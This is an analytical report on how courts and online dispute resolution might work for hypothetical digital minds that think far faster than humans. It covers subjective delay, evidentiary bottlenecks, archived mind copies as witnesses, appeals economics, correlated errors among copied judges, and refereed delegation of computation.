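# Automated adjudication and online dispute resolution at machine speed

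## The question and the terms it needs

In automated adjudication, a program takes in both sides' accounts of a dispute and gives a decision that binds them. It is a form of online dispute resolution (ODR), in which people negotiate, mediate or adjudicate through software, with or without a human decision-maker. Online marketplaces and some courts already use ODR for disputes between people. A few philosophers and economists have described a possible future population of minds that run on computer hardware and think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. To such a mind, a court case of ordinary length could feel longer than several human lifetimes. It is an open question whether anyone could settle its disputes fairly in the time it has.

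Suppose two of these minds, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, have a contract. The designer has agreed to write a program that reconciles accounts, and the client has agreed to pay on delivery. The delivered program fails on a fifth of the client's ledgers, so the client refuses to pay. The designer answers that the contract never mentioned the format those ledgers use. The sum is small, and neither side has behaved outrageously. A human judge could probably decide the matter in an afternoon.

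The problem is the wait for a hearing. In England and Wales, small claims took a median of 41 weeks and a mean of 48.5 weeks to go from issue to trial in April to June 2026, the legal news site Legal Futures reported in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly October to December 2025* had already recorded rises in claims, trials and judgments. For parties thinking at a thousand times human speed, 41 weeks would amount to nearly eight centuries of thought, and each second of the judge's speech at the hearing would give them about seventeen minutes to think.

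Slow courts cause trouble even when every party is a human or a company. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that American courts move too slowly to keep up with AI and that the delay already affects outcomes.

### Digital minds and their speeds

A digital mind is any mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which is software that copies the structure of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems become cheap to make and uses standard economics, physics and sociology to forecast how they would live. To make an em, according to the book's *Introduction*, someone scans a brain, records the features and connections of its cells, and builds a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Nobody has yet made an em, but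 a good enough one would respond to the world much as the original person did, so people could talk with it and persuade it to take a job.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would have experiences. They hold that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation, not on the material that carries it out, so silicon could do the work of neurons. Other philosophers, including John Searle, have rejected that view. Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious about AI systems that do not copy a brain. They think some could be conscious, but that it is not obvious whether present ones are to any degree. They put forward all of these views "very tentatively".

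One of their propositions matters more than the rest here. Subjective time, meaning the time that passes for a mind as distinct from the time on a clock, is proportional to the speed of computation. Run the same computation in half the time, and the same experience results, in the same quantity and of the same quality. If *k* is the speed-up factor, the number of subjective hours a mind gets in one clock hour, then

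subjective time = *k* × clock time.

For a human, *k* is 1. For a mind with *k* = 1,000, a clock minute lasts about as long as a waking day, and a clock hour nearly six weeks.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, argues that experience would speed up or slow down with the hardware. In its thought experiment, every process in someone's mind is slowed down while you talk to them. Their replies come late because the processes that produce them run late. If their experience did not slow down too, they would experience the conversation at a different time from when it happened, perhaps before you had spoken. The argument assumes that the mental processes that take in a question and produce an answer also carry the experience of answering. Someone who denies that, or who thinks no computer could be conscious, can reject the argument.

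Hanson names em speeds with metric prefixes. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one thousandth, so a milli-em experiences a clock hour as 3.6 seconds. The *Introduction* gives a plausible range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Over most of that range, doubling an em's speed roughly doubles its cost. *Fast Em Bosses*, a blog post by Hanson, explains that brains rely on many slow cells working in parallel, while electronic circuits change state far faster, so an em can be sped up a great deal before hardware becomes the obstacle. Near the physical limit, the cost of each further gain rises without bound.

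The typical em in this forecast is a kilo-em. That speed is a natural compromise because slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended, while faster ems would notice signal delays when they met across a city. Kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. Speeds also cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below it, and managers run faster than most of the ems they manage. A dispute between an em and its boss could therefore be between parties running at different speeds, even with no human involved.

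The *Introduction* describes the forecast behind these figures as "educated and often weak guesses", and one of its premises has held up poorly. Hanson expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. By 2026, AI systems that are not copies of anyone's brain had gone well past that point, and no human emulation was in sight. The first fast digital minds, if there are any, may well not be ems. The kilo-em is still a convenient unit, and a speed-up of 1,000 is a reasonable figure to test institutions against, but it is a round number from a scenario and has not been measured.

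### Whether the felt wait matters

A 41-week wait that feels like eight centuries may be no worse for that reason alone. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises this doubt in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), which considers two theories of what makes time feel long. On one, time drags when thoughts run faster than outside events, but a pain seems no worse merely because the sufferer thinks faster while it lasts. On the other, experience comes in separate frames, like film, and a pain feels longer when it has more of them. The best general reason Mogensen can find for counting frames is that more frames might leave less of each minute to unconscious gaps, but then what matters is the clock time filled with pain. Mogensen presents this as a challenge to defenders of subjective time, not as a proof.

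Their favourite reply is a thought experiment about a woman whose recorded brain activity is run as a simulation, once in under an hour and once over decades. Each run feels the same from the inside, so the two lives seem equally good. Mogensen answers that we can call the runs indistinguishable only if we first match up their moments by subjective time, which assumes the point at issue. *The Subject in Subjective Time* tries another route. It argues that if wellbeing counts because it is good for someone, and not just as a quantity of value in the universe, then what matters is how much of it happens to that someone, and more happens to a faster mind. The dispute is unresolved. Mogensen also suggests that amounts of thinking may have no natural unit, which should trouble both camps because it bears on *k* itself. It is easy enough to compare a human with an emulation of that human, but comparing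 a human with a very different mind may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. We therefore can't infer from an AI system's drafting a judgment in ten seconds that its day contains a definite number of subjective hours.

The designer with the unpaid bill has a problem whichever side is right, because contracts, assets and plans go out of date as clock time passes. In the *Introduction* the em economy doubles about once a month, so over 41 weeks it would double nine times and grow more than five hundredfold. The early em era might last only a year or two, so a single small claim would take up a large part of it. By the time the case ended, the disputed program would have no users left, and the client might no longer exist.

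A court can add interest to a late payment, and that may nearly compensate a rich claimant for the delay. But Hanson expects most ems to earn little more than it costs to run them. An em has to pay for hardware, energy and cooling for as long as it thinks, so an em whose fee is late must borrow, slow down or stop.

The designer could avoid the centuries of waiting by slowing down. At human pace, it would pay a thousandth of its usual bill and wait 41 weeks, as any human claimant would. It could even pause altogether and feel no wait. Either choice would remove everything Mogensen and the opposing side disagree about, but the designer would still lose customers to faster rivals, along with the work it could have done in the meantime. An owner whose business depended on an AI system's contracts would suffer the same loss even if the system felt nothing.

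The pace of the economy does help a court in this scenario. A month by the clock is more than eighty years to a kilo-em, so an economy that looks frantic to humans changes slowly to the em. If a court ruled within a clock hour, markets and prices would have changed little. The parties would still experience that hour as six weeks, which would matter for their own affairs, such as wages due and a next job that depends on this one, but human businesses routinely survive delays of that length.

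### The parts of a dispute

This report distinguishes negotiation, mediation and adjudication as ways of resolving a dispute. In negotiation, the two parties deal with each other directly and must both agree to any settlement. For example, a client might offer to pay half of a disputed fee. In mediation, a third person helps them reach a settlement, perhaps by carrying offers back and forth or telling each how weak its case looks, but cannot impose one. In adjudication, a third party hears both sides and makes a decision that binds them even if they disagree with it. A judge does this with the authority of the state, while an arbitrator can do it because the parties agreed beforehand, usually in their contract, to accept the result.

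If the designer and client cannot settle, their case passes through up to six stages. The designer makes a claim, stating what the client owes and why. The client is notified and given time to answer. Both submit evidence: the contract, the program, the test results, and their messages about file formats. The adjudicator gives a decision. The loser may appeal to someone with the power to correct it. The last stage is enforcement, which collects the money awarded. Due process is the lawyers' term for the minimum fairness these stages must provide, such as a real chance to be heard and a judge with no stake in the result.

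Some of the stages, such as gathering evidence, might be easier for digital minds than for people. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, and that these copies could help a court establish what somebody knew or intended. If the client swears that it always meant the contract to cover the odd ledgers, the court could in principle question a copy archived on the day it signed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines private hardware, reports only whether it found wrongdoing, and then discards its memory of everything else. Both proposals have problems. For example, an archived copy woken to testify is itself a mind, with its own interests and possibly objections to appearing.

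Adequate notice might be harder to give. A deadline of one clock minute gives a kilo-em most of a subjective day to reply, but gives no chance to a human or to an em that has slowed down to save money.

Bostrom and Shulman foresee neutral AI arbitration of factual disagreements, which would allow deals that fail today because nobody can say clearly what would count as a breach. They caution that the AI must be honest and objective, and that the people relying on it must be able to tell that it is, which may be hard even for experts and harder for everyone else. They are more confident that AI can help enforce agreements than that it can help people reach them.

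Escrow is a simpler aid to enforcement. The client hands the fee to a third party, or to a program, before the work begins, and the holder releases it when the deal or the dispute is over, so the winner doesn't have to pursue the loser for payment. Two other devices balance speed against the risk of error. A provisional decision takes effect at once, but a reviewer can undo it later. With a challenge window, the adjudicator announces a proposed result, which becomes final only if nobody contests it within a set period.

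### Where evidence can come from

No court for digital minds exists, and nobody can test one, because there are no such minds to be its parties. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Theory, including calculations of speeds and delays, can work out what would follow if fast minds existed, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its premises. Systems already in use show how software handles real disputes in large numbers. They include marketplace platforms, China's internet courts, paid juries of strangers organised through blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) and new services for AI agents (AI systems that buy, contract or otherwise act for someone). Researchers have given case files to language models (AI systems trained on text) and compared their decisions with those of human judges. Lawyers and psychologists have studied what makes people regard a procedure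 as fair. There is also a record of governments and companies whose automated decisions went wrong.

Nearly all of this concerns people, who read, sleep and lose patience at human speed. A platform that closes a case within a week may serve a human buyer well, but the same week would last nineteen years for a kilo-em. AI agents come closer to a kilo-em's pace, but when one loses a case, the loss falls on the person or firm behind it, and whether the agent itself experiences anything is disputed. An experiment with a language model as judge tests only the judge, because nobody in it waits for the ruling or has to live under it. The failures show how fast software can repeat a mistake, but the people it harmed lived at the same pace as the officials and judges who eventually corrected it.

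## How much time a fast court would have

A week on a dispute platform lasts nineteen years for a kilo-em because every delay stretches by the same factor, the speed-up *k*:

subjective delay = *k* × clock delay.

The table applies the formula to some ordinary waits, for minds at a hundred, a thousand and a million times human speed.

| Clock delay | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
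| 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 4.2 days | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 40 days | 11 years | 110 years | 110,000 years |

Anyone planning a court would use the formula in reverse, starting from how long a case should feel. Thirty days from claim to payment would be quick by human standards. To feel that short, a case must finish in 7.2 hours at *k* = 100, 43 minutes at *k* = 1,000, and 2.6 seconds at *k* = 1,000,000.

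Forty-three minutes need not be a rush, because it gives the parties the equivalent of a month to think, read and write. A judge who thinks as fast as they do has the same month. The difficulty comes from anything that does not speed up with them.

### What holds up each stage

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, considers what happens when computing speeds up and the rest of the world does not. Computer switches are about a hundred thousand times slower than ordinary matter allows, but signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light and can get only a little faster. As minds speed up, the length of a case therefore depends more on things other than thinking. Four things can hold a case up: thinking that must happen in a fixed order, the travel time of signals, the arrival of facts from the physical world, and any human who has to act.

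Preparing the claim consists almost entirely of thinking. If the designer with the unpaid bill needs two subjective hours to write out what the client owes and why, the work takes about seven seconds of clock time at kilo-em speed.

Giving notice depends first on how fast signals travel. A conversation feels natural when the reply arrives within a reaction time, roughly a tenth of a second. For a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, that is a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Hanson therefore puts the limit for meetings between kilo-ems at 15 kilometres. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 15 metres. But a lawsuit can proceed by letter. A message through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back takes about a fifth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as three minutes and a mind at *k* = 1,000,000 as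 more than two days. The fastest parties could fit only about thirteen such exchanges into their 2.6 seconds.

The recipient's own speed is a harder problem. A court could set the deadline in the recipient's subjective time, say ten days of thought at whatever speed it runs. But a party that wanted delay could then slow its hardware, so the court would also need a limit in clock time. A deadline that a slow party could not meet would produce more defaults like those in American debt-collection suits. More than 70% of defendants in those suits lose by default because they never respond, according to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, and many of the suits have no merit.

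A court can have a contract or a message log at once, because it is a file, but evidence about the physical world can only be gathered as fast as events happen. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because each shorter sample catches less light and sound. In a dispute over a cooling pipe that drips ten times an hour, a kilo-em would wait about four subjective days between drops. A fifteen-minute phone call to a human witness would take more than ten subjective days.

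Deciding the case is also thinking, but some of it has to happen in order. Sandberg distinguishes a task's total computation from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding processors can't make a task take less time than that chain. A hundred copies of a judge could get through ten thousand messages about file formats in a hundredth of the time. But they couldn't decide in parallel what the contract means, which messages are relevant under that reading, and how much the client owes, because each answer depends on the one before. An appeal repeats this work with a second judge.

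Enforcement takes one message if the fee is in escrow and a program can release it. If a human bank clerk has to approve the payment and takes half an hour, that adds three weeks of waiting at the designer's speed.

### What a faster judge changes

If everyone who has to think about the case runs at speed *k*, then to the parties

felt length = work + *k* × waiting.

Here *work* is the subjective time that the thinking takes, counting only steps that must follow one another. *Waiting* is the clock time spent on signals, physical facts and humans. If the judge runs as fast as the parties, the work feels equally long to them at every speed, but the waiting takes just as much clock time. If a case needs twenty subjective days of work, a kilo-em with a target of thirty subjective days has ten left for waiting, which is 14 minutes by the clock, and the phone call to the witness would take longer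 than that.

A case might keep a human court busy for 40 days, with 39 days of continuous thinking and one day waiting for an inspection. If the lawyers and judge ran at a thousand times human speed, the thinking would take 56 minutes, but the inspection would still take a day. The case would finish only about 38 times faster, and kilo-em parties would experience it as nearly three years. Running the lawyers and judge even faster would save at most another 56 minutes. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, which Sandberg mentions in connection with programs split among many processors.

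Curl and colleagues similarly conclude that in present-day law, however quickly AI drafts, the speed of judges, lawyers and clients limits how far a legal process can accelerate without pushing humans out of it. They want some human involvement to remain, which they call a normative position rather than an empirical finding. Human involvement would be feasible at moderate speeds. At *k* = 100, a human judge who could start at once and finish within a working day would just about meet the thirty-day target. At *k* = 1,000, the parties would wait the equivalent of eleven months for the same day's work.

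A faster judge need not cost more per case. Hanson expects running cost to be proportional to speed over most of the range of speeds. If so, a judge running *k* times as fast costs *k* times as much per clock hour but needs only 1/*k* of the hours, so eight subjective hours of judging cost the same whether they take 29 seconds or a full working day. This does not hold near the physical limits of hardware, or if the judge keeps thinking while it waits for an inspection, though a digital judge could pause.

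Curl and colleagues argue that cheaper legal work does not automatically mean cheaper results, because winning often depends on doing better than the other side, and each side can spend its savings on more work. Digital search could have cut the cost of discovery, the exchange of documents before an American trial, but litigators used the growing mass of files to burden their opponents. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. The data are too thin to establish how much of the cost of discovery is due to digitisation. Still, the incentive to burden opponents would be at least as strong for digital parties, who could make a hundred copies of an advocate and have them all write at once. A judge would then have to absorb their output before deciding, which would lengthen the critical path and raise the cost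 of the case. Page limits, which courts often impose already, would be more useful in a fast court than in a slow one.

### Evidence from archived minds

Digital parties could also offer archive copies of themselves as evidence, which humans can't. Hanson expects ems to keep such copies, and a kilo-em could save one every 0.3 seconds by the clock. *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, suggests using copies from just before a key event. Suppose the client alleges that the designer committed fraud by signing while knowing that its program could not read the odd ledgers. The court could wake a copy of the designer from the minutes before the signing and question it for what the copy would experience as an hour, which would take 3.6 seconds by the clock. The court could then restart the same copy from its saved state and ask again in different words, to check that the wording had not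 produced the answers.

An honest designer's copy would make a good witness because it would know nothing of the later quarrel, but a dishonest designer's copy, made in the middle of a fraud, would have every reason to lie. Hanson suggests that even a shallow reading of minds could help a court detect lies, intent and pain. Little can be said yet about the technology this would require, except that an em's hardware can be inspected in ways a human brain cannot.

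Private intent would be irrelevant in many contract disputes, because courts often ask what a reasonable person would have understood the words to mean. *Rules* observes that in an em society this person would probably be an em. An archived copy of the client might show that it had always meant to include the odd ledgers, but not that the designer should have realised this. Archived copies would help more when the outcome depends on what someone actually wanted or knew, as in fraud cases or when carrying out the instructions of an em that has since retired.

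Inspectors like the one Bostrom and Shulman suggest could deal with secrets. Hanson would give the job to a "spur", a copy made for a short task, which would end quietly if it found no violation. For disputes between two parties, what Hanson calls a "safe" may be more useful. Each party puts in a copy of itself, the copies talk freely, and a single yes or no comes out. If the designer did not want to show its source code to a possible competitor, a copy of the client could read the code inside the safe and report only whether it agreed that the program met the specification.

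A single inspector's usefulness depends on its loyalty. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more elaborate arrangement for treaties between states that distrust each other. Copies from each side form a joint team inside an open-source program that guards them against tampering. Each member can raise the alarm independently. Their messages to the outside are public, and kept short to prevent hidden codes. The team regularly returns to an earlier saved state, so its members take no information back to their own sides. A court could use the same design with one inspector from each party and one of its own, so that neither party would have to trust the other's copy.

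Privacy is one serious objection. A human witness can answer a question and keep the rest to herself, but an archived copy contains everything the mind knew, and whoever holds it can ask more than the court has allowed. Even one-word reports can reveal too much if someone can keep asking for them, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among a million. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility that a capable AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it can reconstruct their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. A rule about access to archives would not prevent that.

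Coercion would be easier to commit and harder to detect. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) argues that emulations (ems) would be far more dependent on others than most human adults are. It quotes an earlier warning by Sandberg that anyone with access to the system could erase or change them, or copy them without leaving a trace. An em whose opponent owned its hardware could hardly refuse to hand over an archive. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that consent protects a mind that someone has engineered to agree.

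Copying also makes the judge easier to manipulate. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let someone experiment on a mind, find its psychological weaknesses and then exploit them in every other copy. Lawyers today can study a judge's past rulings, but a litigant with a stolen copy of the judge could test ten thousand versions of a case on it, resetting its memory each time, and bring to court only a version that won.

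Whoever stores an archive could tamper with it. The court could keep a digital fingerprint of each copy from the moment it is saved, which would expose later changes but not earlier ones. Inspectors have a similar weakness. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing an inspector's source code so that all parties can check how it works. But in discussing AI systems that enforce treaties, they concede that a less sophisticated party may miss a flaw its opponent has hidden in a jointly built system. They suggest that the weaker party build the system and the stronger one inspect it, which works only if the weaker party can build one.

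Chomanski favours competing, independent institutions over a single central one, partly because a mind that can turn to several providers depends less on each. In a court system, this might mean storing archives with several hosts, none of them involved in the dispute, though this would create more places from which someone could steal a copy. Kinship makes independence harder to find, since a host, inspector or judge from a party's own clan would be a poor choice. Hanson uses "clan" to mean all the copies of one original human, who trust one another more than identical twins do. *Rules* predicts that clans will form stronger coalitions than families can, so em law might need stronger safeguards than ours to prevent those coalitions from influencing legal decisions.

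### When one party is slower

So far both parties have thought at the same speed. Now suppose the client is a human who needs ten hours to read and answer the designer's claim, while the designer is still a kilo-em. The table shows how much each party could think during the client's turn under different rules.

| Rule for the client's turn | Clock time | Client can think for | Designer can think for |
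|---|---|---|---|
| Fast clock | 36 seconds | 36 seconds | 10 hours |
| Slow clock | 10 hours | 10 hours | 417 days |
| Designer slowed to human speed | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Designer paused | 10 hours | 10 hours | none |

The fast clock denies the client a hearing. The slow clock follows from Sandberg's observation that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its pace, and it gives the client a fair chance to answer. It also burdens the designer with a wait of more than a year, though the designer can use that time to prepare for every reply the client might make.

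Slowing or pausing the designer removes both effects. The commercial loss might be tolerable for a single turn, since an economy that doubles every month grows by only about 1% in ten hours, but over 40 days the economy would more than double. Consent is also an issue. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg asks whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time, so that it could deal properly with human society. Under such a right, a court could slow a kilo-em to human speed but not pause it. A court that controlled the hardware would also have the kind of power over a party that worries Chomanski.

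The designer might send a slowed copy of itself to court while the original kept working. This would be cheap and would save the business. But the original could spend 417 days researching the case and pass its notes to the copy, so the court would have to stop the two from communicating until the hearing ended.

A human client could instead hire a fast advocate and let the case run on the fast clock. Sandberg would call this a delegation problem. His example is a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading when events described in advance occur but may let anything else through. A client who tells the advocate to accept any offer of at least half the disputed sum has set the same kind of rule. If the designer then offers five years of free repairs instead of money, the advocate must either guess or wake the client, and waking the client puts the case back on the slow clock.

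None of this is necessary if the slow party is also digital, because the court can speed that party up for the hearing. If running costs are proportional to speed, ten subjective hours cost a slow em the same on fast hardware as on its own, but the whole bill is due within 36 seconds. An em that had slowed down because it was poor might need a loan. Speeding up the slower party may be unnecessary if the two are in neighbouring speed clusters, where one thinks about eight times as fast as the other. The faster party would then have eighty hours to prepare for the slower party's ten, an imbalance that human courts see when a large company sues a small one.

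Sandberg also sees an incentive for fast systems to deal mostly with one another and minimize contact with humans. A court that always used the slow clock would strengthen that incentive. Kilo-ems would learn that any contract with a human might end in years of waiting, and would either charge humans more or refuse to deal with them.

### Whether a decision can outrun the facts

Sandberg argues more generally against very fast decisions, because it is rational to act on a condition only when one is certain enough that it holds. That certainty depends on information, which arrives at a rate set by events, sensors and signals. Faster computing therefore helps only until thinking is no longer the slow part. After that, deciding sooner means deciding on less information, with a higher risk of error. In 2013, for example, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the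 Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier. Nobody had time to check the tweet because the market rewards the fastest response.

Sandberg concludes that the real limit on speed may be how much uncertainty is acceptable. For a court one can write this as a rule. Waiting for another piece of evidence is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of error × cost of an error > *k* × cost of one subjective hour's delay × clock hours of waiting.

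Suppose a claim is for $1,000, and an expert's report that takes a day would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 5%. The report is then worth $50. If each subjective hour of delay costs the parties one cent, human parties should wait for the report, because the delay costs them only 24 cents. Kilo-ems should not wait, because they run a thousand times faster and would lose $240. Someone who shares Mogensen's doubts about felt duration would not count tedium as part of the one-cent cost, but a kilo-em that stays awake still pays for a thousand hours of running per clock hour. Fast parties may therefore reasonably prefer a court that makes more mistakes, at least when the sums are small.

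The designer's dispute is close to the ideal case for a fast court because the whole record is digital. The contract, the program, the ledgers and the messages all exist before the client refuses to pay, and the court can rerun the program on the ledgers and count the failures itself. Sandberg's premise still holds, but it adds no further delay because the information was available before the lawsuit began. Only the thinking and a few exchanges of messages still take time, leaving aside whether good judgment needs time for its own sake.

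Few records are that complete, and a court can't tell from the files what is missing from them. The designer may have promised to support the odd format in a conversation that nobody recorded. The court finds out by giving the client notice and hearing its answer, so it can't skip those stages even if it has every document. If the only witness is human, the court has to wait for that person to respond.

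Some disputes depend on facts that do not exist yet. Suppose the designer repairs the program and the client says it will fail again. Sandberg notes that the testing time needed to find bugs is proportional to the average time between failures, and that a program that interacts with people or its surroundings may go a long time between failures, however fast it runs internally. If the fault appears once in a hundred days, as new ledgers come in from human businesses, no court can watch for it in 43 minutes. The court could test the program on old ledgers and keep part of the fee in escrow until the new ones arrived, which would mean deciding who bears the uncertainty before anyone knows whether the repair worked.

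The law can lag as well. Sandberg observes that human societies place slow-changing constitutions beneath faster-changing laws, policies and fashions, and lose meaningful control when these layers drift apart. A kilo-em judge could look up a statute in an instant, but if a human legislature took a year to amend it, parties running at the same speed as the judge would live under the old wording for a thousand subjective years. They would invent new kinds of bargain in that time, and no existing rule would cover the first disputes about them, even though the judge would have all the facts.

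## How appeals could correct errors without stopping the clock

A court that decides in 43 minutes will get some cases wrong, and parties who lose more with every hour of waiting may reasonably accept that. They would have fewer errors to accept if a second judge could correct mistakes afterwards without delaying the cases the first judge got right.

### Letting the losers pick the cases

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains in economic terms how appeals can correct errors cheaply. Losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake. Suppose the judge rejects the designer's claim after misreading the date on which it delivered the program. The designer knows the true date and can prove it, so it has good reason to appeal. If it had lost because the program broke the contract, an appeal would probably waste its money. When wronged losers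 appeal more often than other losers, the reviewer hears a small group of cases that contains most of the errors. Making every trial more careful would cost extra in every case, including those the judge would have got right anyway.

In an invented example, a court gives 1,000 decisions, and 100 of them are wrong. Of the 100 parties who wrongly lost, 80% appeal, as do 5% of the 900 who rightly lost. The reviewer therefore hears 80 wrong decisions and 45 sound ones, corrects 90% of those errors (72), and wrongly overturns 5% of the sound decisions (about 2). That leaves 8 errors the reviewer missed, 20 that nobody appealed, and about 2 new ones, so about 30 of the 1,000 decisions end up wrong, down from 100. The table compares this with other ways of using the same reviewer.

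| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 |
| Review of 125 decisions picked at random | 125 | 94 |
| Review of every decision | 1,000 | 55 |
| Review of appeals only | 125 | 30 |

Reviewing every decision takes eight times as much work as hearing the appeals and still leaves more errors, because the reviewer overturns 45 correct decisions.

Appeals sort the cases like this only at the right price. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, states the condition:

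expected gain from appealing a wrong decision > cost of appealing > expected gain from appealing a sound one.

In the example, $1,000 is at stake. A party who wrongly lost has a 90% chance of winning on appeal, worth $900, and any other loser has a 5% chance, worth $50. If an appeal costs $10, every loser will appeal, so the court should add a fee that raises the total cost above $50. If an appeal costs $1,200, nobody will appeal, so the court should pay part of the cost. Digital parties could probably draft an appeal for very little, so a fast court would usually need the fee. An em with no savings might then need a loan to appeal.

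Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell's theory assumes appeal judges ignore what they could infer from the fact that someone appealed. In the example, 64% of the appealed decisions are wrong, so a reviewer who reversed every one without reading the file would usually be right. Losers would soon notice and all appeal, so an appeal would no longer be a sign of error. Shavell replied that real judges don't behave this way. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that it would look unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason. A court with digital reviewers could go further and mix uncontested decisions in with the appeals, so that the reviewer would not know which decisions had been appealed.

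The theory also depends on what losers believe about their chances on appeal. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model the value of the trial judgment a litigant already holds when deciding whether to appeal, and find that it makes plaintiffs reluctant to appeal and defendants too ready to. Appeal courts correct few errors, however good the judges are, if the parties are pessimistic enough. If only 30% of the wronged losers in the example appealed, the same excellent reviewer would leave about 75 errors instead of 30.

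A short preliminary stage can make review even cheaper. Shavell (2010) proposes letting losers choose between a full appeal and a preliminary stage in which the court decides whether to hear the case. Some would choose the preliminary stage to save money, which would also save the court money. This would save little clock time with digital reviewers but much more with human reviewers, to whom a fast court would want to send very few cases.

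### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

If the reviewer is instead a near copy of the first judge, it reads the same file and reasons in much the same way. It therefore usually agrees with the first decision and corrects only 40% of the errors it sees. When the same 125 losers appeal, the copy corrects 32 errors instead of 72 and leaves 48 in place. Together with the 20 errors that nobody appealed and the two or so that the copy introduces, this leaves about 70 wrong decisions.

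The two judges tend to make errors on the same cases, so one can't correct the other. Their agreement also misleads the parties. To the losing side, it sounds like much stronger evidence than one judge's decision, but nearly all of it comes from the judges' similarity.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about judges voting on a question with two possible answers. If each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is more than half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single judge. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. When each judge is right 90% of the time, one judge makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a majority vote of three independent judges makes 28, and a majority vote of eleven makes fewer than one. But eleven copies of one judge that always vote alike would still make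 100 errors.

Judges who vote in secret and never meet may still not be independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, they may have read the same misleading witness statement, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat through the same heat and noise. Each of these common causes pushes their votes in the same direction. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in arguably every courtroom case, because the jurors all see the same body of evidence.

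Suppose that 60 of the first judge's 100 errors come from files that would mislead any judge, and the other 40 are slips that each judge makes independently. A panel of three would remove most of the slips and leave about 65 errors, while a panel of a thousand would still leave 60.

Larger panels can even make things worse. If a certain kind of confusing case leads each judge to the right answer only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, treating the votes as independent requires holding fixed every influence the judges share, but among cases that share a misleading influence, the judges may well be worse than a coin toss.

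The most convenient reviewer for a fast court would be another copy of the judge, since it would already run at the right speed. A copy restarted from a fresh state would catch slips, but catching a bias that the copies share would take a reviewer with a different history, such as an em from another clan or an AI system with different training. Experiments can measure how far today's language models share their errors. The reviewer could also look at different evidence, by questioning the parties again or rerunning the program on ledgers that the first judge never saw, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the file that misled the first judge.

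A human might differ most from a digital judge, but humans are slow, and few could follow an argument that took fast minds years of thought. In one class of disputes, though, a slow reviewer can still find out who is right, even without being able to repeat the work.

### A slow referee for a long computation

Suppose the designer and the client disagree about what the program produces when it runs on all of the client's ledgers. The run takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the referee can't repeat it. The two sides can nevertheless lead the referee to the error:

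1. Both sides agree on the starting state, meaning the program and the ledgers, and on the rule that turns each state into the next. They disagree about the final state.
2. The designer commits to the state that it says the computer had reached halfway through. It sends only a short digital fingerprint of that state.
3. If the client accepts the halfway state, the disagreement must lie in the second half. If the client rejects it, the disagreement lies in the first half.
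4. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left.
5. The referee carries out that one step and sees whose answer is correct.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over 2^40 steps takes 40 rounds, and doubling the computation's length adds only one more. A dishonest party will be caught because it accepts the true state at the start and asserts a false one at the end, so somewhere in between it must claim that a correct state leads to an incorrect one. The fingerprints prevent it from swapping in a different state later, since nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint.

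*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) turned this idea into a working system. A weak computer sends a job to several powerful ones and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs and ran on commercial cloud servers. The later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a one-round protocol for a class of computations that many processors can share efficiently.

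The number of rounds matters to fast parties who are far apart. If each round needs a message to the other side of the Earth and back, 40 rounds take eight seconds. A kilo-em would experience that as a little over two hours, and a mind at *k* = 1,000,000 as three months.

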